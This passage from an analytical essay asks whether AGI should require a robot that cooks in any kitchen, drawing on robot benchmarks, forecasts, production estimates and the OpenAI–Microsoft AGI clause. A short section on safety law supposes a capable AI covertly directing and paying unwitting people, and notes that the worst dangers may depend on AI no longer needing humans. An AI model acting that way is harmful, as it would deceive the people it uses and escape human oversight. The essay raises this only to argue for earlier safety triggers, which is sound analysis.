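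Cooking could follow either pattern. If robots improve as fast as software but started later, they will stay about the same number of years behind. If they improve at Tesla's rate, they will fall about eight months further behind every year. Tesla's horizon grows by about 0.6 of a doubling in a year, and software grows that much in about four months on its seven-month doubling trend.

*LADDER* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, measures something closer to kitchen work. It increases the number of objects the robot has to move from one to ten, while keeping the scene much the same. A trained robot model succeeded 85.4% of the time with one object, 26.9% with two and never with five. If the model had an independent 85.4% chance of success with each object, it would have managed two about 73% of the time (0.854²). Most of the drop must have another cause, and a likely one is the model's training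 on short jobs with short instructions.

The robot did better when a general AI model gave it one step at a time and checked each result in an image. With this help, it succeeded 58.4% of the time with two objects and 8.3% with five. So its 50% horizon was between two and five objects, which a person could move in perhaps ten seconds.

This comparison with software is somewhat unfair to robots, because the cook is held to a higher standard. METR's main figures are for 50% success, while the Metaculus cook may fail with at most 1% of dishes. METR hasn't measured a 99% horizon, which would take many more tasks and very short ones. But we can estimate how often a model with a 16-hour horizon would fail at software tasks that take half an hour, about as long as a simple dinner. METR fits a logistic curve, in which each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. This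 gives a failure rate of nearly 5%. The exponential curve that Toby Ord has suggested gives about 2%. On either estimate, an AI that can do many two-day programming jobs would still exceed the cook's 1% failure limit on half-hour ones.

### What forecasters expect

In October 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave the competent cook a 27% chance before 2030, compared with 88% for the bug-free code and 83% for the proofs. By January 2025, the forecast for the proofs had risen to 90%. The forecast for the cook hardly changed. It was 26% in December 2024, with a range from 12% to 54%, and still 26% in September 2025. The mean that September was 33.5%, well above the median, so a minority must have thought the cook quite likely. Traders on Manifold put the chance at 24% in the same month.

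These figures are too old to show what forecasters thought in late 2026. They came before a robot did chores in 30 new homes, and forecasts about other robots have since become more optimistic. The estimated chance that someone will, before 2030, sell a general-purpose robot that costs under $20,000 and learns new tasks from video rose from 45% in late 2025 to 74% on Metaculus by July 2026. Between June and October 2026, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* moved from August 2030 to February 2030.

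A robot that can make a cup of coffee looks much more likely than one that can cook competently. In May 2026, Manifold's market on Wozniak's coffee test gave a 73% chance that a robot would pass before 2029, with 20 minutes allowed to make the cup. The market is small, uses play money, and is newer than the figures for the cook. Even so, limits in robots' hands can't explain the whole difference between 73% and the cook's 26%, since both jobs need hands. Much of it probably comes from the cook's stricter rules on variety and reliability.

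Other forecasts show a similar pattern. Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) asks about a robot that can change a baby's nappy reliably and safely. The expected date is nine years later than for a reliable household robot, and one would not want a 1% failure rate there either. Metaculus also carries forecasts on what robots will be able to build, written with Epoch AI. The table lists these next to the two questions about AGI:

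| Event | Expected date | When forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine matches a kindergartner at Lego | March 2027 | November 2025 | 219 |
| Weakly general AI | September 2027 | October 2026 | about 1,800 |
| Robots on sale can build IKEA furniture | November 2029 | October 2026 | 32 |
| Robots on sale can build a personal computer | February 2030 | October 2026 | 23 |
| General AI, including robotics | November 2030 | October 2026 | about 1,900 |
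| A reliable, general household robot | August 2032 | November 2025 | 53 |
| General-purpose robots can build a small house | August 2032 | October 2026 | 16 |
| A robot on sale can change a nappy | July 2041 | November 2025 | 18 |

In a copy of Metaculus dated 26 October 2026, the general AI system is forecast to arrive a little over three years after the weakly general one, down from about four years in July. Robotics explains only part of that gap, because the general system must also pass harder digital tests. The robot forecasts suggest that assembly may not be what delays the general system. A robot that anyone can buy is forecast to build a computer nine months before the general system, which has to assemble one model car, is forecast to arrive. However, only 23 people contributed to the computer forecast.

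Subtracting one median from the other is also a poor way to estimate the gap. The range for the weakly general system runs from September 2026 to November 2029, and the range for the general one from March 2028 to October 2036. The ranges overlap, so one person may expect the easier system later than another expects the harder one.

In the same copy, the median forecast puts the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after the weakly general one, around January 2030. That is ten months before the median date for the system that can build the model car, a modest test of assembly. The comparison is uncertain because the two forecasts come from different groups, only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, and the range around the 28-month estimate runs from 8 months to almost 10 years.

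Individual experts also disagree. Holson thinks useful home robots could arrive in as little as six years, while Brooks is far more doubtful about humanoids. Marcus predicted that in 2026 domestic humanoids would be "all demo and very little product". This has held up fairly well, though by October a company was trying to sell home cleaning by humanoids.

### Why the gap could last

Physical trials take place in real time. If a robot needs ten minutes to make an omelette, a thousand attempts will take about a week of nonstop cooking and use two or three thousand eggs. METR says that about a thousand runs of a software test should take around a day if nothing breaks, since many copies of the model can work at once. A laboratory can also run several robots at once, but it has to buy and maintain each of them.

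*LADDER* ran 2,024 simulated attempts for each system because running thousands on real robots was infeasible. Its real-robot tests covered only some of the systems, with at most five objects and 12 attempts at each task. The systems ranked in the same order on real robots as in simulation. This is encouraging, but all the tasks consisted of picking things up and putting them down on a table, which is much easier to simulate than frying an egg.

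Extra time also seems to be of limited help to robots. *MotorMind* (2026) describes a general vision-language model that controls a simulated robot without any robot training. It succeeded in 66.7% of attempts with 300 seconds, and no more often with 450. Its success rate fell to 50% with 900 seconds and was 60% with an hour. These differences may be partly luck, but they give no sign that the robot used the extra time well. *LADDER* found something similar with trained robot models. Half of the failed attempts made no further progress after the first 28% of the time allowed, often because the arm kept moving without reaching the object.

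Physical mistakes are harder to undo than digital ones. A programmer can try a change on a copy of a program and delete the copy if it fails. A robot can practise in a simulated kitchen, but if it burns a real dinner, someone has to replace the food. Digital mistakes, such as deleting a company's records, can be expensive too, so the difference is one of degree. It still makes companies more cautious about letting a robot learn on the job.

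Lee, who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, makes a more general version of the argument in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. He thinks that "these things always take longer than you think they will", because physical businesses need a lot of capital and must solve many practical problems. One of his examples is Starship's delivery robot, a box on wheels that carries lunch to people at four miles an hour. His median estimate for AI no longer needing humans is 50 years. That milestone would require machines to do nearly all physical work, so the estimate is little help in predicting when a robot might cook dinner. But his examples count against assuming that a simple robot will spread as fast as an app.

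Manufacturing is another constraint. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that rate, they would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't think the trend is reliable, because it starts from very few robots and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing.

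Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if, at the end of 2027, robots suddenly became useful enough for demand to soar. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money isn't a constraint, and usually at least two years elsewhere. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and the world's 2026 supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year even if nobody else bought any. They conclude that by the end of 2030 companies could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million, which is still fewer than the number of people a new version of a chatbot can reach in a day.

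Only one robot has to pass the kitchen test, so slow manufacturing would delay the first pass only if robots need to be common before they can become good enough to pass, for example because they learn from one another's work. Slow manufacturing could still keep robot cooks out of ordinary homes for years after the first pass.

### Why the gap could close

The strongest reason to expect robots to catch up is that general AI models can now direct them, so any improvement in the models' digital skills may also improve the robots. Epoch AI reported in early 2026 that Figure had connected its robots to OpenAI's models so the models could direct them, and that Musk had said his company's Grok model would direct Tesla's Optimus.

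*LADDER* shows how large the effect can be. In the best-performing system, GPT-6 Astra looks at a camera image and chooses one ready-made movement, such as a grasp, then looks again and chooses another when the arm has finished. This system completed 62.0% of the tasks, which averaged 4.7 objects each. A second system that chose ready-made movements used a less powerful model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and completed 40.1%. No system that used a trained robot model to produce the movements completed more than 29.6%, even when the simulator supplied the correct steps and confirmed whether each one had worked.

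Astra had help that a cook wouldn't get, because the simulator paused while Astra was thinking and gave the system the exact distance to everything. But directions from an AI model also helped on real robots. A trained robot model working alone completed 1.2% of the longer tasks on one type of arm and 5.6% on another. With a general model directing it, it completed between 31.0% and 58.3%.

The team also tested general models separately on the reasoning involved, using still images. The best ones broke an instruction into the right steps 93.1% of the time, so better planning would help little on tasks this simple. They were worse at keeping track of which objects were where. The best model got this completely right for 70.8% of the images, and Astra for only 53.2%. Claude went into the bathroom in Phil's flat because of this weakness. It is mostly a digital problem, so it may well shrink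 as models get better at understanding images. Most of the remaining failures came from not reaching or gripping the object, which is harder to fix by improving the model that gives the directions.

AI can also speed up research on robots. Models already write much of the software that researchers use, and some have trained simple controllers for simulated legs. But the benefit is limited if the rest of the work stays slow. Suppose programming and analysis take 60% of the time in a robotics project and physical work takes the other 40%. If AI made the programming and analysis ten times faster, the project would take 0.6 ÷ 10 + 0.4 = 0.46 of its original time, making it a little over twice as fast. Even if programming and analysis took no time, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast. To do better, AI would have to replace physical trials, probably by making simulations accurate enough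 to trust.

Producing more robots could reduce the shortage of training data. A million robots that each recorded eight hours of work a day would collect about 330,000 years of data in a year, over three times what Goldberg thinks robots would need to match a large vision-language model. There could be that many robots by 2030, on Denain and Rivière's figures. But their scenario begins with robots that are already useful enough for demand to soar, so much of the problem would have been solved before the data arrived. Robots with narrower jobs may help to start the process, although moving boxes would produce little data that is useful for cooking.

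Denain and Rivière mostly leave out two things that could make production grow faster. First, robots could help build more robots, though this would matter only after companies had made many capable ones. Second, very capable AI could run the expansion, which Denain and Rivière assume ordinary managers and engineers will do. The AI could start without robots by planning factories and instructing human workers, much as Claude directed Phil. In that case, a large lead in digital capability would help physical capability catch up.

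### The self-driving precedent

Self-driving cars are the most common warning against optimism about robots. In 2022, Marcus reminded Musk that he had promised in 2015 to deliver truly self-driving cars within two years, and had said much the same every year since. Holson was able to buy a ride from Waymo 15 years after the company began driving on public roads. METR notes that Waymo was claiming thousands of miles between human interventions by 2017, long before it earned much from its cars. If we count from April 2025, when Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying homes it had never seen, the same 15-year delay would bring us to 2040.

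In some ways a kitchen is harder than a road. A car mainly has to control its speed and direction while avoiding contact with things, whereas a cook touches things constantly. Any car with the right electronics can completely record its driver's actions by logging the wheel and pedals, but a video of a cook doesn't capture the forces the cook applies. Towns also build their roads to similar rules, and Google could map them in advance. Sending Waymo's car to a country it had no map of would be closer to the kitchen test than the service Holson eventually used.

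In other ways, cooking is easier than driving. A car at 60 miles an hour has to react in a fraction of a second, and a mistake can kill people. Most cooking mistakes only spoil food, and a robot can chop an onion slowly if there is no time limit. Developers of kitchen robots also start with better tools than Waymo's engineers, who began before neural networks became good at recognising objects and long before general models could suggest what to do about a blocked road.

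The 15-year delay also includes work that the kitchen test doesn't require. It runs from an early demonstration to a service the public can buy, and selling a service requires permits, insurance, repair crews and customers. The kitchen test requires only a public demonstration, though a very reliable one. The most relevant delay is therefore the time it takes to get from a robot that usually works to one that almost always does.

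The rates of progress that METR measured can give a rough answer. If failures occur at a constant rate, a robot that succeeds half the time has an average of 0.69 failures per job. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time has 0.01. So failures have to become about 69 times rarer, which takes just over six doublings of the average time between them:

| If the time between failures doubles every | Time to go from 50% to 99% |
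|---|---|
| 89 days, like software horizons since 2024 | 1.5 years |
| 7 months, like software horizons since 2019 | 3.6 years |
| 20 months, like Tesla's cars | 10 years |

The best results for household chores in late 2026 were only a little above 50%. Robots might do those chores with 99% reliability by about mid-2028 at the fastest of these rates of improvement, or by about 2037 at the slowest. Cooking will probably take longer, because no robot can yet make twenty dishes in unfamiliar kitchens even half the time. If a robot reached that level tomorrow, its failure rate would have to halve about every six months for it to pass before the Metaculus deadline of January 2030. Software has improved that fast, but Tesla's cars have improved much more slowly.

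## What would change if the kitchen test were required for AGI?

Requiring the kitchen test would delay the day when people could call a machine an AGI, without changing what any machine can do. The delay matters only where something depends on the label, and a definition that suits one use of the label can be useless for another. Forecasters use it to say what they are predicting, and a government might use it to decide when a law applies. Until 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract that depended on it.

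### Forecasting the slowest part

If AGI requires several abilities, it arrives when the last of them does:

T(AGI) = max(T(digital), T(physical))

A robot that can cook in any kitchen will probably come last, so requiring one would make the forecast probability of AGI much lower. On Metaculus's 2024 forecasts, someone who treated three of Marcus's five tasks as the standard for AGI would have called it nearly certain, while someone who also required the cooking robot could have given it a probability of at most 27%. They could have given these different answers even if they agreed about what every machine would be able to do.

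The average date for having both parts can even be later than the average for the slower part. Suppose, with invented dates, that the digital part is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2032, the physical part is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2034, and neither affects the other. Their averages are 2030 and 2032. But in one case out of four, the physical part arrives in 2030 and the digital part arrives in 2032, which moves the average date for having both to 2032.5.

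The bigger problem is that AGI forecasts would become less informative. Someone who expects machines to do all office work by 2028 and someone who expects that in 2039 could both forecast 2040 for an AGI that cooks. An accountant deciding whether to retrain needs to know when machines will be able to do office work.

### How much work needs a body?

A digital-only definition of AGI has the opposite fault, because a minister who heard that AGI had arrived might expect it to do every job. How much work the definition would leave out depends on what we count as physical. A primary school teacher, for example, has to be in the room but spends little of the day lifting things.

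The consultancy McKinsey estimates that non-physical work takes up about two-thirds of American working hours, which leaves about a third for physical work (reported by Robotics and Automation News, 2025).

Figures for work that someone has to do in person are much higher. Dingel and Neiman estimate that jobs people can do at home account for 46% of wages, which leaves 54% for other jobs. According to the Federal Reserve's *The Ability to Work Remotely* (2021), 42% of workers in February 2020 had occupations that didn't require physical presence, so 58% had occupations that did. Epoch AI used GPT-4o to classify tasks instead of whole jobs, and estimated that people could do only 34% of them remotely. By the same classification, people could do all five of the most important tasks from home in only about 13% of occupations.

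Classifying work by the strength it requires gives an even higher figure. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics classed 30.3% of civilian work in 2025 as sedentary, but much of the other 70% is only "light" work, and a shop assistant who stands all day may do little that requires dexterity. These estimates suggest that in the United States, a digital-only AGI would leave out about a third of working hours if we count only physical work, and more than half of wages if we count all work that must be done in person.

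A government that prepared only for digital AGI would be preparing for the wrong occupations when capable robots arrived, and the workers it left out would be poorer than average. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, had a language model rate how closely each of 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping, relates to each of 52 human abilities used at work. They then weighted the ratings by how much each ability matters in each of 774 occupations. Pile-driver operators were the most exposed to robotics and university teachers of foreign languages the least. Exposure was higher in jobs with lower wages and lower educational requirements, the reverse of the usual pattern for generative AI. The index measures how closely the work matches what robots might one day do. It doesn't account for cost or for what robots can do now, which may be why airline pilots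 rank fourteenth.

A label that required cooking would miss something just as large. Epoch AI estimated what would happen to the American economy if AI automated only remote work, using a standard formula for combining two kinds of labour:

Y = A[αR<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)N<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Y is output, A is the level of technology, R is remote work, N is in-person work, and α is the remote share, set at 34%. The number ρ determines how easily one kind of work can replace the other. In Epoch AI's pessimistic case, ρ is −1, which means they are poor substitutes. In-person work then becomes the bottleneck, so even an unlimited supply of digital workers multiplies output by only 1/0.66, or about 1.5. Epoch AI also assumes that half of the people who lose remote jobs move to in-person ones, which expands in-person work by about a quarter, so the economy roughly doubles. In the optimistic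 case, which Epoch AI's analyst thinks is more likely, the economy grows more than tenfold.

These are theoretical results, and the optimistic one relies partly on how well the economy held up when people worked from home during the pandemic. But if even the pessimistic one is roughly right, the economy could double without any machine qualifying as an AGI, because none could pass the kitchen test.

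The wait could also be long. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example in which machines automate mental work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. Between those dates, labour's share of income settles at around half. The 80-year gap comes from an assumption that physical tasks need vastly more computing, so it isn't a forecast. But it shows why a single label for both kinds of work would serve people badly if they were trying to plan for the automation of mental work.

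### A safety rule that comes too late

Suppose a law required outside inspections once a developer had built an AGI, and defined an AGI as a system that could cook in any kitchen. A system with no body can do scientific research, break into computers and persuade people to do things. Even if a system did all of these better than any human, the law would not require an inspection until the system could also cook in any kitchen.

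Such a system could also affect the physical world by directing people. In the coffee trial, Phil lit the wrong gas burner on Claude's instructions. This did no harm because he had volunteered and could see the pan. A more capable system could direct people who didn't know its purpose, and could pay them if it had access to money.

It is worth tracking what robots can do, because the worst dangers may depend on AI no longer needing people, and that requires physical ability. A system that destroyed the workforce that maintains its power stations would soon stop running. But cooking is an odd way to measure that ability, since a robot might learn to replace an electrical transformer long before it could make an omelette. A system could also do enormous damage while it still needed people.

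If safety laws applied only to AGI, the requirement would also exempt household robots that fail the kitchen test. Such a robot can still leave oil on a lit hob, and it needs safety rules because it can't cook reliably. A sensible law would have a separate trigger for each danger, such as the ability to break into computers or to move heavy objects near children, and would not need to define AGI.

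### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

OpenAI and Microsoft tried for years to make a contract depend on AGI. In 2019 OpenAI said it would license some "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

That gave both companies a large financial interest in the definition. Lawyers could argue indefinitely about the phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement used a different test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is much easier to measure, but it isn't a test of intelligence, since a narrow product that sold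 extremely well might pass it.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights were to last until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

A kitchen requirement in that contract would have favoured Microsoft, since its exclusive rights would have continued for as long as no robot could pass the test. OpenAI would have had a strong reason to argue that cooking has nothing to do with intelligence, and the panel would have had to settle that question before deciding who could sell access to the software.

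The latest version avoids the problem because none of its published terms would change if OpenAI declared that it had built an AGI. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't contain the term AGI. Willison infers from the wording that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder also reports this. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the expert panel and any duty to announce AGI were also removed.

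A lot of money depends on those terms. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that Microsoft earned $10 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI between July and September 2026, nearly 11% of its total revenue. Both companies had good reason to define AGI precisely, but they ended up using calendar dates instead.

### What a pass and a failure are worth

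Some people want to know whether a machine is general without having a law or a contract in mind. For them the kitchen test can serve as evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight:

P(general | pass) = P(pass | general) × P(general) ÷ P(pass)

The kitchen test can be evidence that a system is general only if "general" is defined in a way that doesn't already include cooking, such as having the breadth of a human mind. Otherwise the test would be part of the definition.

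In an invented example, 40 of 100 general systems and 2 of 100 narrow ones can pass the kitchen test. A pass raises the probability that a system is general from 50% to about 95%, because 40 of the 42 systems that pass are general. A failure lowers the probability from 50% to only about 38%, because 60 of the 158 systems that fail are also general.

Now suppose that companies have built robots specifically for the test, and 20 of the 100 narrow systems pass. A pass then raises the probability to only about 67%. Any famous test with a prize would probably become weaker evidence in the same way. The first pass might be strong evidence of general intelligence, and the tenth much weaker evidence, even if the tenth robot cooked better.

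Failure becomes far more informative if each system first gets a capable robot body and time to practise with it. If 90 of the 100 general systems would then pass, and still only 2 of the narrow ones, a failure lowers the probability to about 9%:

| Invented pass rates | Probability of being general after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| General 40%, narrow 2% | 95% | 38% |
| General 40%, narrow 20% | 67% | 43% |
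| General 90%, narrow 2%, with a good body and practice | 98% | 9% |

Making the test a requirement amounts to writing 0% in every row of the last column. That would be correct only if every general system passed, and some fail even under the favourable conditions in the third row.

Requiring the kitchen test also means ignoring everything else we know about a system. Suppose a system fails in the kitchen under the conditions in the first row, but passes an unrelated test that general systems are ten times as likely to pass as narrow ones. The odds that it is general are 60 to 98 after the failure and 600 to 98 after the second test, or a probability of about 86%. Someone who required cooking would have ruled the system out after the first test. The numbers support treating a pass as strong evidence, at least until companies start building for the test, and a failure as a reason to find out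 what went wrong.

### Three of five

One alternative is a cluster rule like the one in Marcus's bet, under which a system qualifies by passing enough tests on a list. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a general system has an 80% chance of passing each test, a narrow system has a 20% chance, and the results are independent:

| Rule | General systems that qualify | Narrow systems that qualify |
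|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 94% | 5.8% |
| At least three of five, including the kitchen | 78% | 3.6% |
| All five | 33% | 0.03% |

Requiring the kitchen test wrongly excludes another 16% of the general systems and correctly excludes another 2% of the narrow ones. That could be worthwhile if mistaken claims of AGI were very harmful, but usually it would not be.

However, the assumption of independence makes the cluster rule look better than it is. Four of Marcus's tasks are digital, so a system that is good with text and code may pass several of them for the same reason, which would make three such passes weaker evidence than they seem. Cooking is the only task on the list that tests something very different. That is a fair argument for giving it extra weight, but not for making it a requirement. A better list might include several unrelated physical tasks, so that a system that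 was bad at handling eggs could show its dexterity in other ways.

### Two milestones

Another option is to announce digital and physical achievements separately. People could then say that a machine had matched human breadth in digital work in one year and in physical work in another. This would suit forecasters and would have told the minister which jobs to worry about. Researchers who write about "Physical AGI" already do this in part.

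Some work, such as surgery, needs both kinds of ability at once. If one company's software reached the digital milestone and another company's robot reached the physical one, it would also be unclear whether to call that AGI, because no single machine would have both abilities. In practice, a company that reached the digital milestone would be tempted to leave out the qualifier and announce "AGI", and many headlines would repeat it.

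### A profile of abilities

A profile scores each ability separately instead of setting a single threshold. The most developed example is the AI Capability Indicators from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on economic policy. The indicators rate AI on nine scales, including language and the manipulation of objects. Each scale has five levels, and the top level is equivalent to full human ability.

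The OECD puts the best robots at level 2 for manipulation. A typical level 2 task is picking up toy blocks from a table and putting them in a container. Slippery or elastic materials are still difficult. "Robotic intelligence", which covers acting independently in the world, is also roughly at level 2, while the best language models are roughly at level 3 for language.

On these scales, setting a table is a typical level 3 task for manipulation, and unloading a dishwasher is level 4. A cooking robot that chooses ingredients based on what is available is an example of level 4 robotic intelligence. By this measure, a robot cook would be two levels above the state of the art but still one level below full human ability.

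The OECD's ratings, which it calls a beta version, date from June 2025, before Figure's robot worked in 30 unfamiliar homes. Figure's robot has also unloaded a dishwasher, but that isn't enough to put it at level 4. It did so in a familiar kitchen, and one successful run doesn't show that it can do the task "accurately and consistently", as the OECD requires for each level.

The kitchen test would also be useful in the profile. The OECD found 11 benchmark tasks for the lower levels of manipulation, but nothing that covers levels 4 and 5 comprehensively. Cooking twenty dishes in several unfamiliar kitchens would help fill that gap, without determining whether a system counts as AGI.

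People add up the nine ratings because one number is easier to remember, but the total can mislead. *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares the ratings with what each occupation requires and calculates how far AI falls short. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, office and administrative support has the smallest total gap, and food preparation and serving is among the next smallest. This is surprising because no robot can yet do a cook's job in an ordinary kitchen.

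A hypothetical example shows how a total could produce this result. If a kitchen job needs two more levels of manipulation and two more of robotic intelligence than AI has, and nothing else, its total gap is four. If a lawyer's job needs one more level on six different scales, its gap is six. The kitchen job looks closer to automation, even though AI falls short on the two abilities needed to cook the food. The OECD says its measure doesn't predict job losses. A defender of the kitchen test could add that a total at least can't hide a failure on a single compulsory item.

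### The best case for requiring it

The history of the OpenAI–Microsoft clause also supports the case for requiring the kitchen test. When a company can choose its own definition of AGI, it may choose one based on profits. A cluster rule gives a lot of power to whoever writes the list, and a developer whose system is judged by a profile of scores can advertise the best one. An investor who had agreed that nothing counts as AGI until it can cook in any kitchen would be harder to mislead with an impressive exam result.

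Outsiders could also check the result for themselves. Almost anyone can tell whether dinner has been served and is fit to eat, whereas judging a proof in advanced mathematics takes years of training. Choosing the kitchen on the morning of the test would keep it out of the model's training data, which exam questions can leak into. These advantages depend on well-run trials, because a hidden operator could be controlling the robot, and a few good meals are weak evidence that it meets a 1% failure limit. A machine built specifically to pass could also undermine the test, though a robot that could cook twenty dishes in any stranger's kitchen would be so useful that few people would call it a cheat.

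Requiring the kitchen test would bring "general" in AGI closer to the word's ordinary meaning. If physical work takes up a third of all working hours, someone who packs boxes for a living could reasonably ask why a machine that can't do any of it is called general. The usual answer is that "general" describes the intelligence, not the machine, just as a person who can't move still has general intelligence. That is correct, but most people who hear that a company has built a general intelligence won't make the distinction. They will expect it to help in the kitchen, so a definition that doesn't require this will need explaining every time someone uses it.
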